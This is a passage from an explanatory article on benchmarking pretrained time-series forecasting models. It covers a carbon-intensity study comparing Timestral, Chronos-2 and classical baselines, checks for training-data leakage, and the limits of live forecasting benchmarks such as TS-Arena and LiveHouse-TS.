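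The study's carbon intensity data is missing for some hours, and the software partly fills these gaps by interpolating between the values on either side. The history given to a model can therefore reflect a reading from after the forecast began, which a live forecaster would not have. Pumped-storage power stations caused many such gaps in October 2026, affecting 55% of the hours in one zone and 42% in another. All the methods received the same filled data, so none had an obvious advantage, but their errors may differ from those in real use.

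The table gives the average percentage error across the nine zones.

| Method | 2025, 361 forecasts per zone | After 15 October 2026, 14 forecasts per zone |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209M parameters | 6.21% | 8.01% |
| Timestral, 5M parameters | 6.25% | 8.42% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% |
| Decision trees | 7.35% | 9.22% |
| SARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% |

On the 2025 data, the pretrained models' errors were 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than those of both baselines. They beat SARIMA in every zone. However, they may have benefited from training on some of this data, because Chronos-2 was released after most of 2025 had passed and Timestral after the year had ended.

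The differences in the newer data run in the same direction, ranging from 0.73 to 1.33 points. Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that 14 forecasts could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and so reports all six comparisons as "not determined". Four would have passed the usual significance test, but the caution is sensible because the forecasts start daily and last four days, so they overlap heavily and together cover only 17 days. In one Norwegian zone, carbon intensity did not change during that time.

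Nicolaysen also checked whether the pretrained models' advantage shrank on the newer data, as it should if leakage had helped them in 2025. The change ranged from a gain of 0.08 points to a loss of 0.39, and no loss was large enough to count as a warning under the preregistered rule. As a share of SARIMA's error, the larger Timestral's advantage fell from 18% to 14%, and Chronos-2's fell from 15% to 9%. Leakage could explain part of these declines, but so could the difference between a full year and two weeks in October.

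The pretrained models' forecast distributions were also better than SARIMA's on the new data, with a CRPS 21% to 24% lower. Chronos-2's 80% intervals contained 81% of the true values, which makes its very poor CRPS in LiveHouse-TS look even less plausible.

The baselines were specialised but not especially strong. Nicolaysen fitted both to data that ended a year before each test period. The decision trees used the latest 24 hours and a few calendar features, while the pretrained models received 341 days of history. None of the methods used weather forecasts, although some dedicated carbon-intensity models do. The results therefore support using a pretrained model over a simple local one, but do not show that it would beat the best local model.

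Since registering the study, Nicolaysen has also issued daily forecasts to analyse later with the same code. They go out a few hours into each 96-hour period, a looser deadline than TS-Arena's, so the first few outcomes may already exist.

### What live tests leave out

Live benchmarks depend on sources that publish often and for free, so they tend to use data from power grids, weather stations, financial markets and websites rather than hospital records or a company's sales. The kinds of data they use are also the most common in public training corpora, so a live test may be a poor guide to how a model will perform on an unusual private series.

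Forecasts of series that update rarely can take years to score. LiveHouse-TS lists China's annual economic output with forecasts five years ahead, so a forecast made in 2026 will not have a complete score until the 2030s.

TS-Arena's test series also become less new over time. If a developer trains a model on German electricity demand through 2026 and enters it in TS-Arena in 2027, the test on that series is a temporal hold-out. TIME's collections, by contrast, were unfamiliar at first, but their outcomes are already public.

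Conditions also change, and nobody can rerun a live test for a model that did not exist at the time. A model that joins during a mild winter may look better than it would in an energy crisis. Comparing models only on the rounds they share makes the ranking fairer, but a new model's results still cover only the conditions since it joined.

Meyer and colleagues publish an archive of past rounds every quarter, starting with the first quarter of 2026, so that researchers can test new models without a long wait. Users have to make sure that the model's training data ends before the first round in the test. Timestral has no published cut-off date, so only rounds after its release on 15 October 2026 are certain to qualify.
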